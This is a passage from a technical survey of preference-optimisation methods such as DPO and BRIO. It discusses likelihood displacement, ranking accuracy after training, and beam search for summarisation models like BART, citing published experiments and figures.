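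Razin and colleagues showed the practical risk when they trained two decoder-only chat models to refuse dangerous requests, using pairs of each model's own answers. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. On the training prompts, DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma 2B from 80.5% to 54.8%. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the drop. Adding a cross-entropy term also prevented it, but filtering raised the refusal rate more.

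Displacement is common but often harmless. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on it, yet DPO remains widely used. Some decline is even unavoidable. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, point out that for outputs drawn at random from the reference model,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, P\bigr) \le 0.$$

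Any change to the model lowers the average log-probability of outputs sampled from the reference model. If the reference model has just been trained on the winners, they resemble its typical outputs, so their log-probability should fall too. The same applies to BART, so training should be judged by which outputs become more likely, not by whether the average log-probability of BART's own samples declines.

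*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) suggests why text can improve despite displacement. After DPO training of the decoder-only Llama 3.1 8B, most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in each response had typically dropped by about 10. A few tokens therefore account for much of the fall, while the rest of the text stays about as probable. A penalty on changes in the response pair's combined length-normalised probability reduced the effect and improved results on both chat and general benchmarks.

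### Displacement under BRIO

BRIO's ranking term can have the same effect, because it also depends only on a difference. Razin and colleagues' analysis covers SLiC's hinge loss, and nothing in it requires a decoder-only model. With BRIO's length-normalised scores, the ranking update lowers the winner when

$$\frac{\|g_w\|^2}{|y_w|^{\alpha}} < \frac{g_w\!\cdot g_l}{|y_l|^{\alpha}},$$

which is more likely when the loser is short. The hinge limits the damage, because the push stops once the winner leads by the margin.

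The cross-entropy term gives further, indirect protection by raising the probability of the reference text. This raises the winner's probability only to the extent that the two texts have similar gradients. Similar gradients are likely when ROUGE determines the winner, but less certain with a critic for humour or factual accuracy, which may give its highest score to an output that looks quite different from the reference.

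The strength of this protection depends on the settings. In BRIO's published loss, cross-entropy raises the probability of the reference text with a weight of 1. With the CNN/DailyMail settings, the ranking term raises the probability of the best of sixteen 60-token candidates with a weight of at most $100 \times 15 / 60^2$, or 0.42. With the XSum settings and 25-token candidates, the maximum is about 217. Cross-entropy can therefore give much less protection on XSum until most pairs have met their margins.

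A cross-entropy term on the winner acts more directly on its probability. In Yuan, Zeng and colleagues' experiments on decoder-only models, DPO lowered the probability of both outputs, while losses with such a term, including CPO and RRHF, raised the winner's probability. In *Rethinking DPO* (2025), adding the term to DPO worked well at a weight of 1, but a weight of 10 pulled the model far from the reference model.

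A purely relative loss can also damage the generated text. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) analyses DPO in a toy model that ignores word order. If the winner is "The council approved the budget" and the loser has "rejected" instead, training shifts probability towards "approved approved approved approved approved", because only "approved" distinguishes the winner from the loser. Real networks use context, but the example suggests why BRIO trained on ranking alone could no longer generate usable text.

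Liu and colleagues did not report how BRIO changed the winners' probabilities. Google's *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* reports a 4.93% gain in ROUGE when checkpoints of PEGASUS, an encoder-decoder model, were chosen by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts given text. The gain was 3.96% when they were chosen by ROUGE itself. Token-level prediction is therefore worth monitoring during ranking training as a way to limit harm.

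### Ranking accuracy after preference training

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, define ranking accuracy as the share of pairs in which the model gives the winner at least as high a probability as the loser. The decoder-only chat models they tested stayed below 60% on most common preference datasets. The table gives results on one of these, AlpacaFarm. The ideal figures are what perfect training would achieve, at the median of several values of β:

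| Model | Sum, measured | Sum, ideal | Average, measured | Average, ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B (DPO) | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 7B (DPO) | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B (RLHF) | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B (RLHF) | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

Sums probably do worse because winners tend to be longer.

Chen and colleagues trace the problem to the reference model. If the reference model's log-probability is higher for the losing response by $c$, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only when the DPO loss on that pair is at or below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. With β at 0.1, the loss has to fall from its starting value of 0.693 to 0.313 when $c$ is 10, and to 0.007 when $c$ is 50. Training normally stops long before that. When they trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered pairs by the time held-out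 loss was lowest. It mostly increased the margin on pairs that were already in the right order.

DPO's objective permits some wrong rankings, because even its ideal model can give the preferred output a lower probability than the rejected one if the rejected one started out much more probable. But the ideal model's ranking accuracy is above 90% in most cases, so the objective explains only a small part of the errors. Most of them remain because training stops far short of the ideal.

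Higher ranking accuracy doesn't always mean better text. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Pythia, accuracy and win rate rose together early in training. Once the model had moved far from its starting point, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell.

A summariser's wrong ranking of candidates may also be hard to correct through training. Adams (2023), in *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, trained models for scientific summarisation on different selections of ranked candidates. For relevance, the best selections had large gaps in metric score and an order that already largely matched the model's own ranking.

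### Beam search after DPO

Ranking errors matter for BART because beam search chooses outputs by probability. Under DPO's ideal model, the most probable output is the one with the highest sum of reward and β times its log-probability under the reference model. With β at 0.1, an output whose reward is 1 higher than another's is still less probable if its reference log-probability is more than 10 lower. To choose by reward alone, a program would have to subtract the reference model's log-probability from the trained model's for each finished candidate.

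Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues tested beam search on Pythia 2.8B after DPO training on Reddit summaries. A beam width of 5 raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10% to 15% compared with a width of 1. Wider beams produced much longer summaries and lower win rates, which the researchers interpret as over-optimisation of the learned reward, but BRIO-trained BART kept improving up to a width of 100. The models and measures differ, but the results suggest that a DPO-trained BART needs its beam width tuned on validation data.

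BRIO's ranking accuracy of about 80% isn't comparable with Chen and colleagues' figures, because it was measured on pairs of the best and worst candidates by ROUGE, the metric that also ordered BRIO's training pairs. Preference datasets contain much closer pairs, often with disputed labels and outputs from other models. A fair comparison would train the same BART model with each loss, then test both versions on the same held-out pairs, using summed as well as average token log-probabilities.
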